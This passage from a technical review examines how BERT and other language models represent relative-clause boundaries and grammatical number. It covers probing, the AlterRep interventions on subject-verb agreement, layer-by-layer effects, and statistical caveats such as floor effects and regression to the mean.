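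In all 13 models tested, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the distance between subject and verb was shorter in the "think" version than in the "see" version at most layers, and longer in the "expect" version. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, against a usual distance of 2 to 3. The "to" in "him to eat" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one. Agreement could explain the shorter distance, since only "he ate" pairs a subject pronoun with a tensed verb.

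To rule this out, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and replaced the model's vector for "expect" with its vector for a verb like "think", or the reverse. In 8 of the 13 models, both the distance from subject to verb and the distance from "what" to the subject changed in the predicted directions. This is good evidence that models distinguish kinds of embedded clause, but weaker evidence for phases. The vector for "think" may only encode that words like "he ate" are likely to follow, and the phase account needs the extra assumption that sharing one phase outweighs being split by another. The clauses they studied are also complements of verbs, not relative clauses, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on what they found.

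*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on Greek object relative clauses, in which the subject can come before or after the verb with no change in meaning. The probes were trained to tell which order a sentence had, using three Greek-language models of 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was at chance up to the word that opens the clause, because the sentences are identical up to that point and the models read from left to right. After that word, accuracy was above chance from the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones.

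This differs from BERT's flat profile, but the studies are hard to compare because word order within a clause is a different property from being inside one, and the Greek probes used only four summary statistics per sentence instead of full hidden vectors. Other methods might still recover the word order from the last layers. The probes' weights also changed sign around layer 22, so a direction that means one thing at an early layer can mean the opposite at a later one.

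### Readable but unused

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles subject-verb agreement. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores make fewer grammatical errors, as they should if probes measured what models rely on. It compared 32 models using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. For subject-verb agreement, the accuracy of the three grammar probes explained at most about 4% of the differences between models, and none of these relations was statistically significant. The paper also examined individual sentences in four difficult test sets on agreement and on gaps. In three of the sets, the probe's success at finding the crucial link matched the model's success on the sentence only 40 to 60% of the time in most models. These results are correlations, so they don't show that the models ignore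 the information.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found the gap within single models. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, although Mary is nearer, much as the verb in the skater example must agree with the skater and not the officers. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the right person in every sentence of this kind, while the model itself chose the right paraphrase only 58.3% of the time. The test had just 24 such sentences, in three languages, and the authors report the best result over all layers, which biases the probe's score upward. But the probe also worked for verbs it had not been trained on, which the probes on the six smaller models largely failed to do.

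Lu and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers. In instruction-tuned models, moving the vectors along the direction the probe found had no effect. But accuracy on questions about these sentences rose by 37 percentage points when the researchers copied in whole vectors from another sentence, about ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. A push along the boundary directions in BERT could have failed in the same way, no matter how accurate the probes were.

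## Pushing the masked verb into or out of the clause

The probes were trained on past-tense sentences, but testing agreement requires verbs that show number. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore ran the test on present-tense sentences that Marvin and Linzen created in 2018.

### The test sentences

Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, by filling templates with every combination of words from fixed lists. They used separate templates for people and things, which kept out sentences like "the apple laughs". The templates with two nouns come in all four combinations of singular and plural, so half of their sentences contain an attractor and half, such as "The skater that the officer loves is happy", do not.

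Ravfogel and colleagues kept the sentences in which a relative clause modifies the subject and the main verb is "is" or "are". Both forms are very common, so rarity should have little effect on BERT's choice between them. The original set covers active subject clauses and both types of object clause. They added matching sentences with the two passive types and used 1,750 sentences for each of the five clause types.

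Restricting the verbs to "is" and "are" probably also makes the task easier. Unaltered BERT-base gave the correct form the higher probability in 95% of the sentences with attractors. Goldberg had tested a wider range of verbs after relative clauses and measured only 84 to 89% accuracy, even though about half of his sentences had no attractor.

Ravfogel and colleagues pushed only the vector at the blank, one layer at a time, using eight boundary directions and a strength of α = 4. They stopped at eight because, according to an earlier version of the paper, the eighth probe still classified more than 70% of words correctly for all five clause types. In the main results, the directions came from probes trained on the same type of clause as in the test sentence.

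### The probability of error

The outcome measure compares only the two verb forms:

P(err) = P(wrong form) / (P(wrong form) + P(correct form))

If BERT gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.05 in the skater sentence, the probability of error is 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. The denominator excludes the remaining 0.35, which BERT assigns to words such as "was" and "looks".

The probability of error comes from *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2020), which compared LSTMs with people completing sentences. It is the rate at which a model would err if it picked one of the two verb forms at random according to their probabilities. Accuracy counts a sentence as correct whenever the right form is more probable, by any margin. A rise in the probability of error from 8% to 22% on a single sentence would not change accuracy, so this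 measure picks up much smaller effects than accuracy does.

The probability of error also doesn't show whether a push makes both verbs less likely. If a push cut the probabilities of "is" and "are" to a tenth of their original values, the probability of error would stay the same. Tracking the sum of the two probabilities would reveal the drop, but Ravfogel and colleagues report only the ratio. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which steers agreement in newer models, includes a similar check. It adds up the probabilities of "is", "are", "was" and "were" and leaves the vector unchanged if the total is too low.

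### Predictions and results

If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, an inward push should raise the probability of error in sentences with an attractor, and an outward push should lower it. The paper predicts this for all five clause types, although strict grammar supports it only for the object clauses. Neither push should affect the probability of error when both nouns have the same number, or when the sentence has no relative clause, as in "The officer [MASK] nice".

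The table gives the largest changes for BERT-base, averaged over the five clause types.

| Sentences | Push | Largest change in P(err) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with an attractor | Inward | Up 14 points | 7 |
| All with an attractor | Outward | Down 2 points | 6 |
| With an attractor, BERT wrong before the push | Outward | Down 16 points | 6 |
| With a relative clause but no attractor | Either | No significant change | Middle layers |
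| Without a relative clause | Either | No significant change | Middle layers |

Pushing the masked verb into the clause raised the average probability of error from 8% to about 22%, as the grammatical account predicts, but only in the middle layers.

The result for the outward push is much less certain. The fall of 2 points is small, it is the best result from a dozen layers, and the error bars before and after the push overlap. But overlap is a crude test here because the same sentences appear in both conditions. If the error fell slightly in nearly every sentence, the effect could be reliable even though the sentences differ widely. The paper doesn't report a test on the change within each sentence, which would settle this.

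### Why the outward push did less

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a floor effect. The average error was 8%, so the outward push could lower it by at most 8 points, while the inward push could raise it by up to 92. This must explain some of the difference, and a rough calculation shows how much.

BERT's last step gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. It follows that

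ln(P(err) / (1 − P(err))) = score of wrong form − score of correct form

A push changes the probabilities by changing these scores. The same change in the score difference changes a probability much less when that probability is near zero, so we can compare the two pushes more fairly using scores.

| | Score difference | P(err) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any push | −2.44 | 8% |
| After the inward push (layer 7) | −1.27 | 22% |
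| Expected from an equal shift the other way | −3.62 | 2.6% |
| Expected from three fifths of that shift | −3.15 | 4.1% |
| After the outward push (layer 6) | −2.75 | 6% |

If the outward push had shifted the scores as much as the inward push did, the error would have fallen by about 5 points instead of 14, so the floor accounts for most of the gap. The next row adjusts for distance, because the outward push moves the vector only three fifths as far when the verb is already outside the clause. This reduces the expected fall to about 4 points, still twice the fall that Ravfogel and colleagues found.

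This calculation treats the average as if it came from one typical sentence. BERT is confidently right in most sentences and wrong in a few, but splitting the sentences into those two groups gives nearly the same numbers. A bigger weakness is that the two results come from different layers, and the inward push may have had less effect at layer 6 than at layer 7.

The inward push had its largest effect at layer 7, but Ravfogel and colleagues report that errors fell after the outward push only at layers 5 and 6. The sentences and the 8% starting error rate are the same at every layer, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why the outward push helped at layer 6 but not at layer 7. The smaller BERT models also suggest that lack of room isn't the explanation. They make more errors to begin with, so they have more room to improve, but the paper describes only rises in their error rates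 after the inward push and no matching falls after the outward push.

Another likely reason for the small effect is that the vector can change little. BERT probably already represents most masked verbs as clearly outside the clause, and later layers may treat "outside" and "far outside" alike. If so, the effect would be small even on a perfect measure with no ceiling.

Verbs inside the relative clause would make a good test of these explanations. In "The skater the officers [MASK] is happy", the outward push crosses the boundary and the inward push should help. These verbs also leave more room for improvement, since BERT-base got only 79% of them right in Goldberg's test when the clause had no "that". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested newer left-to-right models and found that most were still prone to attraction from the main subject when processing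 a verb inside an object clause. If the outward push had the stronger effect on these verbs, the asymmetry would come from crossing the boundary and not from the inward direction itself.

### The sentences BERT first got wrong

To avoid the floor effect, Ravfogel and colleagues separately analyzed sentences in which BERT preferred the wrong form before any push. In these sentences, the outward push lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and switched BERT's preference to the correct form in up to 30% of cases. The 30% is the best result from trying several different numbers of directions, so it may not come from the eight used elsewhere.

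If half of the 8,750 test sentences have an attractor and BERT gets 5% of those wrong, the group contains only about 220 sentences, many of them built from the same few words.

The way these sentences were chosen creates a bigger problem, regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme first measurement tend to be less extreme the second time, even if nothing useful happened in between. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, give the example of eight students who failed a language test, took a refresher course and raised their average from 57.4 to 60.4. A standard test suggests that the course worked (p = 0.04), but the improvement is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the selection of low scorers (p = 0.16, assuming that the average for all students was 75).

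In the simplest case, the expected second measurement is

μ + ρ(y − μ)

where y is the first measurement, μ is the average of the whole population and ρ is the correlation between first and second measurements. The closer ρ is to zero, the further the selected cases drift back towards μ.

Without a push, BERT gives exactly the same answer every time, so ρ is 1 and the scores don't drift. Any push that changes the scores by different amounts in different sentences lowers ρ. Suppose the wrong sentences started with an average error of 70%, which is plausible because the paper plots them on a scale from 50% to 80%. With μ at 8%, a correlation of 0.74 would lower their average error to 54%, which would account for the whole 16-point fall without any effect from clause structure. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes bell-shaped data and an unchanged overall average, but the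 correlation it requires isn't especially low.

The 30% figure is even more susceptible to this problem. Accuracy on these sentences is 0% before the push because of how they were selected, so every change of preference counts as an improvement. The figure excludes cases where the same push turned a correct verb into an error, because those belong to a different group.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends a comparison group that did not receive the treatment. For BERT, the equivalent is to apply random pushes to the same sentences it initially got wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues made random pushes, but they show the results only for other groups of sentences. The inward push is a second check, because regression to the mean would make both pushes lower the error on these sentences, while under the grammatical account the inward push should raise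 it. Ravfogel and colleagues plot both pushes but give a number only for the outward one.

The 2-point fall is small, but in one respect it is better evidence than the 16-point fall, because it covers every sentence with an attractor rather than a selected subset. The sentences BERT got wrong make up 5% of that set, so a 16-point fall among them lowers the overall average by only 0.8 points. The other 1.2 points or so must come from sentences BERT already had right. Random disturbance would be more likely to raise the error in those sentences, since the error was already close to zero.

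### What the controls rule out

Two kinds of sentence without a relative clause served as controls. The first has a single noun, as in "The officer [MASK] nice". In the second, the masked verb is in a clause that completes the meaning of another verb, as in "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice". In the middle layers, neither push had a significant effect on either control or on sentences with a relative clause whose noun matched the subject.

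The result for single-noun sentences is weaker than it looks because the error rate on them is near zero even without a push. BERT-base made no errors on Goldberg's simple sentences. If its probability of error there is about 1%, a shift in scores as large as the one from the inward push would raise it to only about 3%. General damage to the model's representation of grammatical number could therefore be almost undetectable in these sentences.

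The sentences about bankers are a more specific check, though they are harder for BERT, which scored 83% on this construction in Goldberg's test. The masked verb is inside an embedded clause that is not a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that if BERT recorded the boundaries of all embedded clauses in the same way, the pushes should have affected agreement here too. An outward push, for instance, would have made BERT treat the verb as part of the main clause, where it should agree with "bankers". The pushes had no effect, which suggests that the directions are specific to relative clauses.

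The sentences with matched nouns help check whether the push also changes BERT's representation of number, since such a change would affect those sentences too. This check matters because Arehalli and Linzen found that plural attractors mislead both people and LSTMs more than singular ones do. If BERT is similar, most of the 14-point rise may come from sentences with singular subjects, and without the matched sentences it would be hard to tell whether the rise came from moving the boundary or from changing the representation of number.

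None of these controls rules out the possibility that the inward push makes BERT rely more on the nearest noun. In the single-noun and matched sentences, the nearest noun gives the right verb form, and in "The bankers knew the officer", it is the actual subject. The experiment lacks a sentence with an attractor but no relative clause, such as "The farmer near the parents [MASK] happy", a pattern in Marvin and Linzen's set. Under the grammatical account, the inward push would not change the verb there, while greater reliance on the nearest noun would produce "are".

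As a last control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the pushes using ten random subspaces, each with eight directions, instead of the boundary directions. This produced very small changes in some BERT-base conditions, but none followed the predicted pattern. Altering eight random directions is therefore not enough to produce the 14-point rise.

This control uses the same number of directions as the real push but doesn't match how far the push moves the vector. A push multiplies the vector's component along the chosen directions, and eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for, on average, about 1% of a vector's squared length. If the boundary directions account for more than that, the real push also moved the vector further. A stricter control would scale the random pushes to move the vector the same distance.

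Random pushes could also do harm despite their small effect on "is" and "are". Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, pushed words other than nouns and verbs along eight random directions. This multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average. They changed many words per sentence instead of one, so the disturbance was greater, but their result shows that a ratio of two verb forms could miss a lot of damage.

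### How large is a rise of 14 points?

The inward push nearly tripled the average probability of error, to 22%, but BERT must still have preferred the correct verb form in at least 56% of sentences, and probably in many more. When BERT prefers the wrong form, the error probability is at least 50%, so if it did so in more than 44% of sentences, the average would be above 22%.

If BERT had treated every pushed verb as agreeing with the noun inside the clause, with the same confidence as before, the error would have risen 84 points, from 8% to 92%. By strict grammar, only the two object types should change. A complete reversal in those two and no change in the other three would raise the average error by about 34 points. The actual rise was less than half of that.

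Hao and Linzen put the largest effect in the 2021 study at "no more than 35 percentage points". They don't say which result they mean, but the closest match is the share of initially wrong preferences that the outward push reversed, which was up to 30%. Unlike the 14 points, that figure concerns the outward push, covers a small selected group of sentences, and counts changed preferences instead of averaging probabilities. It therefore doesn't estimate how strongly the inward push affects BERT's verbs.

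Their own experiment produced a large effect. Using sentences from the 2021 study, they found directions that separate singular from plural subjects and pushed vectors to the other side. At their strongest setting, each component ended up at minus four times its original value, the same change AlterRep makes with α = 4 when it pushes a component across the boundary. When they did this to every word at layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Changing only the masked verb's vector in the last layer lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

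Hao and Linzen conclude that linear representations like those Ravfogel and colleagues altered influence BERT's behaviour, but that other representations, possibly non-linear ones, ultimately determine it. The 14 points can be read this way, but the two experiments intervene at different stages. Number directly determines the verb form, whereas the clause boundary can only help determine which noun the number should come from, and later layers still have to retrieve it. If the blank has already received the number of "skater" before the push, moving the verb into the clause comes too late to change much, even if BERT relied on the boundary earlier.

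Later layers may also have rebuilt the boundary from the unchanged vectors of "the officers love". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that replacing a single word's vector had only a small effect on agreement from early in a model's training to the end, even though that word was the attractor.

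## Why the middle layers matter

Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer of BERT above the input, but the inward push raised the agreement error rate only at some of them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested six sizes of BERT. The push raised the error rate at layers around the middle of the network in five of them, and at no layer in the smallest.

| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Layers where the inward push worked | Share of the way through | Share of the vector along eight random directions |
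|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12 to 17 | 50–71% | 0.8% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5 to 8 | 42–67% | 1.0% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4 and 5 | 50–63% | 1.6% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 | 50% | 1.6% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 | 75% | 3.1% |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | None | – | 6.3% |

The last column is the average share of a vector's squared length that lies along eight random directions, which equals eight divided by the number of entries in the vector.

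In BERT-large the responsive layers start at layer 12, which is the last layer of BERT-base. The response therefore seems to depend on a layer's relative depth in the network rather than its layer number. Four-layer models can show this only roughly. BERT-small and BERT-mini both have four layers and differ only in vector width, but one responded at layer 2 and the other at layer 3.

The results for the small models are also less certain. Only the inward push had the predicted effect in them, and random pushes changed their error rates more than in BERT-base. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for layers where the boundary push had a larger effect than the random ones. The random effects were probably larger partly because the small models have shorter vectors. If every model received pushes along eight directions, as BERT-base did, a random push altered about six times as much of the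 vector in BERT-tiny as in BERT-base, which would have made a boundary effect hard to detect. BERT-tiny also has only two layers, so a push after the first leaves one layer in which the changed boundary could affect anything else.

Timing is the most natural explanation for why the middle layers matter. A record of the clause boundary helps BERT take the verb's number from "skater" rather than "officers", so it can help only while BERT is passing that number to the masked verb. If this explanation is right, BERT-base should be doing so in about layers 5 to 8. Ravfogel and colleagues did not track number, but two later studies did.

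### Erasing number at the noun and at the verb

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, located where BERT-base transfers number from the noun to the verb by erasing it from one or the other. They masked the verb in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected in 2016. At each layer, they used INLP to remove directions from the noun vectors and, separately, from the masked-verb vectors until a probe could no longer predict number. This took between 17 and 70 directions for nouns and, at every layer above the input, between 13 and 44 for masked verbs. They then erased number from one word at one layer and checked how often BERT still preferred the correct verb form.

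Erasing grammatical number from the noun's representation should reduce accuracy only until that information has spread to other words. At the masked verb, erasing it should reduce accuracy only once the information has reached that position and remains there. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, alongside the layers where the boundary push worked. Layer 0 is the input.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb | Inward push on the clause boundary |
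|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 27 to 32 | 1 to 4 | Not as predicted |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | More errors |
| 6 | 22 | 1 | More errors |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | More errors (largest rise) |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | More errors |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | Not as predicted |
| 10 | 0 | 29 | Not as predicted |
| 11 | 0 | 33 | Not as predicted |
| 12 | 0 | 23 | Not as predicted |

Above the input layer, removing equally many random directions never caused a drop of more than one point, so the losses come from removing information about grammatical number, not from damaging the vector in general.

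Subject-verb agreement in BERT depends on the noun's vector up to about layer 6 and on the masked verb's vector from about layer 10. At layers 7 and 8, erasing grammatical number from either word's vector alone lowers the agreement score by less than 10 points, so other words' vectors must also contain the number by then.

A second experiment supports this. Lasri and colleagues set some of the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, to zero across ranges of layers. When they stopped the masked verb from drawing directly on the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, and blocking layers 6 to 10 was enough to cause nearly all of this drop. When they stopped every word from drawing on the noun, accuracy fell by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect in either case. They conclude that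 information about number moves from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words.

The 40 points may slightly overstate the indirect route, because this cut also stopped the noun from attending to itself, which may have damaged the noun's own vector. Cutting attention also did less harm when the noun and verb were further apart, so the percentages may not apply to sentences with a relative clause between them.

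Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions learned from masked verbs did not hurt agreement when done at the noun, nor did erasing the noun's directions at the masked verb. An intervention can therefore fail because its directions were learned from the wrong kind of word.

### Reversing number in sentences with a relative clause

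Many Wikipedia sentences have nothing between the subject and the verb, so number might move on a different schedule in the skater sentence. Hao and Linzen avoided this problem by using the sentences of the 2021 study itself. In each of five trials they trained probes on a fresh sample of 4,000 subject vectors and used INLP to find up to eight number directions at each layer. They then replaced a hidden vector h with

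h − α(c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₖbₖ)

where each b is a number direction and each c is the component of h along it. A component c becomes c − αc, or (1 − α)c. With α = 1 it disappears, with α = 2 it becomes its mirror image, and with α = 5, their strongest setting, it becomes −4c.

AlterRep defines α differently, so its α = 4 matches α = 5 in Hao and Linzen's method for a component that crosses the boundary. AlterRep also sets every component to one chosen side, while Hao and Linzen's method reverses every component, whichever side it started on. The two methods give different results when the probes classify a word differently, as in the earlier example with components of −0.5 and 0.2.

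| | Along the first direction | Along the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| AlterRep, inward, α = 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| AlterRep, outward, α = 4 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Reversal, α = 5 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

After a reversal, the two probes still give different outputs, but the outputs are swapped. The result also depends on what the vector encoded before. If BERT had wrongly encoded a singular subject as plural, reversal would correct the mistake, whereas a push towards the plural would strengthen it. AlterRep is better for questions about one particular value, such as what happens if the verb is inside the clause.

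AlterRep's drawback is that it may produce combinations of components that few real words have. If the eight boundary probes had accuracies falling evenly from 90% to 70% and made their errors independently, only about one word in six would lie on the correct side of all eight planes, yet AlterRep puts every word there. The probes' errors are probably not fully independent, which would make the problem smaller. Reversal keeps the original mixture of strong, weak and contradictory components, so its output may look more like an ordinary vector of the opposite kind.

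When Hao and Linzen reversed the encoding of subject number in every word's vector at layer 8, BERT chose the wrong verb in 84.6% of sentences. When they reversed it only in the subject's vector, BERT was still correct in 57.5%, so by layer 8 the choice of verb no longer depended on the subject's vector alone.

The results differ between types of sentence, which the average doesn't show. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" shows that the subject is singular. In sentences like this, reversing the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero at every layer from 0 to 6. It had no effect in sentences where a verb inside the clause also shows the subject's number. The skater sentence is the same type as the author sentence. Its number apparently stays with the subject until about layer 6, or at least any copies elsewhere are too weak to outweigh a strongly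 reversed subject.

In layers 10 to 12 the reversal had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied it to every word. They suspected that the directions learned from subjects no longer mattered there, so they trained new probes on the vectors of the main verb. With directions from these probes, changing only the masked verb at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. The main experiment also gave similar results on 25 other copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting values.

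### How the boundary fits between noun and verb

Both studies of number find that number information is transferred from the noun mainly between layers 6 and 8. Lasri and colleagues' results suggest that it is reliably present in the masked verb's vector only from about layer 10. The inward push had its largest effect at layer 7, when much of the information had been transferred from the noun but was not yet reliably present at the verb. The remaining layers still have to bring number information to the masked verb from the words around it. If the masked verb's vector records the wrong clause, those layers could bring the number of "officers" instead.

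Comparing the interventions on the masked verb's vector also helps address the earlier worry that the inward push might simply damage the record of number there. At layers 5 to 8, the boundary push raised the error rate, while erasing number raised it by at most one point. From layer 9 on, erasing number raised it by 9 to 33 points, while the boundary push did not have its predicted effect. If the push worked by damaging the number record, it should have raised the error rate most from layer 10 on and very little at layer 7.

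This argument has a gap, because erasing information from a representation is different from pushing the representation to a wrong value. Later layers may easily restore erased information but be less able to correct a strong wrong value. A closer comparison would apply Hao and Linzen's reversal to the masked verb at layers 5 to 8, using directions learned from verbs.

The layers where a disturbance affects BERT most depend on what is disturbed, which is evidence against explaining the profile by a general sensitivity in the middle layers. In the studies of number, the noun's vector mattered most in early layers and the masked verb's in late ones. When Elazar and colleagues tested BERT on masked words in ordinary text, erasing word class did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, and erasing whether a word belonged to a name did the most damage at layer 4. Phrase boundaries were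 the only property that mattered most in layers 5 to 7, close to the range for relative clauses.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) offers some support, though only from probes. It trained structural probes on BERT-base and BERT-large and recorded the layers at which they recovered different parts of a sentence's grammar. Links within a phrase such as "the brilliant architect" appeared first, and those between the main verb and its subject or object came later. The study also examined 1,000 sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a noun stands between subject and verb. When BERT-base succeeded, it tended to build the structure inside the subject phrase first and align the subject with the verb around layer 5. When it failed, the alignment tended to come too early. A model would be likely to make such mistakes if it retrieved the subject's number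 before identifying where the subject phrase ends.

But BERT-base failed on only 16 of the 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, too few to establish what causes failure. The pattern was also reversed in BERT-large, which aligned subject and verb too late when it failed, around layer 12 instead of layer 5. If BERT-large normally aligns them at layer 5, the timing explanation also has to account for why boundary pushes worked at layers 12 to 17. This is possibly because the probes were run on sentences with the verb in place, while BERT has to infer a masked verb from its surroundings, which may take more layers. The sentences also contained prepositional phrases and no relative clauses.

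The timing explanation predicts that in BERT-large, number should leave the noun and reach the masked verb at around layers 12 to 17 as well. Lasri and colleagues' erasure experiment would test this directly, but they ran it only on BERT-base. If number in BERT-large reached the verb by layer 10, say, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

### The same handover in other models

Left-to-right models also seem to stop relying on the subject's vector before the last layers. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) set individual neurons in GPT-2 (single entries of its hidden vectors) to the values they would have had if the subject were switched between singular and plural. They then measured how the model's preference between verb forms changed. When a relative clause or even a single adverb separated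 the subject and verb, the effect peaked at the input and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effect kept growing up to the last layers.

Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign of two distinct mechanisms. There may be a simpler explanation if they changed neurons at the subject. In a left-to-right model, the last layer's vector for a word is used only to predict the next word, so the subject's final vector can affect a verb that follows immediately but not one further on. The fall to zero would then show only that information about the subject's number has to reach later positions before the last layer.

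This can't be the full explanation, however, because Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also found two layer patterns in BERT, depending on whether other words separated the subject and verb. BERT predicts a masked verb from the vector at the blank in both cases. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether BERT has two mechanisms or one mechanism whose result it uses in two ways. Either answer is compatible with the timing explanation for the skater sentence, where the subject and verb are always separated.

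Finlayson and colleagues also found that in larger GPT-2 models, the strongest neurons at each layer had smaller effects and the peaks extended over more layers. BERT's boundary effect may follow a similar pattern, since it covered six layers in BERT-large and four in BERT-base.

A similar handover occurs in more recent models, in a task unrelated to grammar. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Four months from May is". To change the starting month, they took the average vector for another month, subtracted the average vector for "May", and added the difference to the vector for "May". This changed the answer when they did it in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. They also altered the vector of the last word, from which the model predicts the month,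 and this changed the answer in roughly the last third. The switch between the two was sharp in all three models.

In BERT-base, the noun's number also mattered up to layer 8 of 12, two-thirds of the way through. The match may be partly luck, since calendar arithmetic and agreement are very different tasks. Still, it makes it more plausible that these networks generally transfer information from the source word to the place of prediction, and that a record guiding the transfer matters only until the transfer is complete. Haim and McNamee did nothing comparable to pushing the clause-boundary representation in layers 5 to 8.

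### Layers where the push did nothing

The push did not have its predicted effect at layers 1 to 4 or 9 to 12 of BERT-base, and the likely reasons differ.

An obvious reason why an early push does not harm agreement is that BERT does not use the boundary yet, but this is not a full explanation. Layers add to the vector they receive, so a verb pushed at layer 3 to be represented as inside the clause should still be represented that way at layer 5, where BERT does use the boundary. Something must either undo the push before layer 5 or prevent it from working in the first place.

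Erasing the noun's number at the input caused a 32-point drop, even though BERT doesn't move the number until several layers later. A noun has its number from the start, and in many sentences nothing else can restore it once it is erased. The masked verb, by contrast, gets its clause information from other words. A push leaves those words unchanged, so the next layers can supply the correct boundary again.

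It is unclear whether a push in an early layer would last. Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase boundaries at one layer and tested how well probes could recover it at masked words in later layers. The start of a phrase was harder to recover after an erasure in the upper layers than in the lower layers, which suggests that an early push would fade. The end of a phrase was hard to recover after an erasure in either, which suggests that an early push could last.

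The pushes in the early layers may also have used the wrong directions. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their training examples as ordinary words such as "book" and do not mention masking them, but the push changes the representation of a masked word. Lasri and colleagues compared the directions that encode number in masked and visible verbs, and found that they had little in common in the first few layers and aligned closely only from layer 6. If the clause boundary behaves like number, pushing along directions learned from visible words would do little to the masked verb's encoding of the boundary in the early layers, but would change it from the middle layers on. This could produce much of the early part of the profile without any change in when BERT uses the boundary. High probe accuracy in the early layers would not reveal the problem if it was also measured on visible words, but testing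 the probes on masked words at each layer would.

Another possibility is that BERT first records the boundary non-linearly, in a form that a push along straight directions can't change. Hao and Linzen's success with linear directions for a subject's number at layers 0 to 6 shows that BERT's early layers use linear records of some properties. But number is a simple property that comes with the word itself. The end of a relative clause depends on several words, and BERT could well record it in a more complicated form.

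A null result from erasing the clause boundary at the masked verb in an early layer is no evidence that the boundary is unimportant, because erasing number there also has almost no effect. At layer 1, Lasri and colleagues' erasure reduced a probe's accuracy on the masked verb's number by 33 points, so the vector already held a good deal of information about number. BERT needs number to choose the verb, yet erasing it from the masked verb at any layer from 1 to 8 lowered agreement accuracy by at most one point.

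The null results in the late layers are much more informative. Few layers remain that could undo a push, and Hao and Linzen's equally strong reversal at layer 12 shows that the masked verb's vector can still be changed at this depth. The boundary push at the same position and depth probably failed because information about the subject's number had already reached the masked verb.

Layer 12 also gives the most direct check on whether the boundary directions overlap with grammatical number, because only the final step that turns the vector into word probabilities comes after it. If the push had shifted the representation of number at that layer, the probabilities of "is" and "are" should have changed. They didn't, which is evidence against an overlap at layer 12. The directions at layer 7 are different, though, and could still overlap with number there.

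Hao and Linzen's first attempt at layers 10 to 12 also did nothing, and anyone who had stopped there might have concluded that BERT no longer used a linear record of number. A null result from the late boundary pushes could mislead in the same way, because the boundary directions come from words all over the sentence and not from main verbs in particular. The risk is smaller than in the early layers if the boundary is represented similarly in masked and visible words by the late layers, as number is. Repeating the late pushes with boundary probes trained on masked main verbs and masked verbs inside the clause would remove most of the remaining doubt.

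The simplest test for the early layers is to push the masked verb's representation into the clause at layer 2 or 3, then classify it with the layer-5 probes. If the verb is classified as outside the clause again, the intervening layers have undone the push. If it is still classified as inside, BERT must be using some boundary information that the early push did not change.

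## Whether one boundary representation serves all clause types

The pushes described so far used directions from probes trained on the same type of relative clause as the test sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried directions from probes trained on other types. For example, they pushed the representation of the blank in sentences like "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy" along directions that separate words inside and outside passive clauses such as "welcomed by the employee". If BERT represents the end of every relative clause in the same way, directions from other types should work as well as those from the same type.

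### Borrowed directions

Five clause types give 25 pairings of directions and test sentences. The clause types match in 5 pairings and differ in the other 20. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted that both groups would change the probability of error by the same amount. Mismatched pushes produced a similar pattern to matched ones but had smaller effects, although the researchers give no figure for the difference. They conclude that BERT's representation of the boundary is partly common to all relative clauses and partly specific to each type.

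The result is an average over the mismatched pairings, so it supports some sharing, but not necessarily among all five types. Directions from object clauses with "that" might work perfectly on object clauses without "that" and fail on active subject clauses. The average could then be the same as if every pairing worked moderately well.

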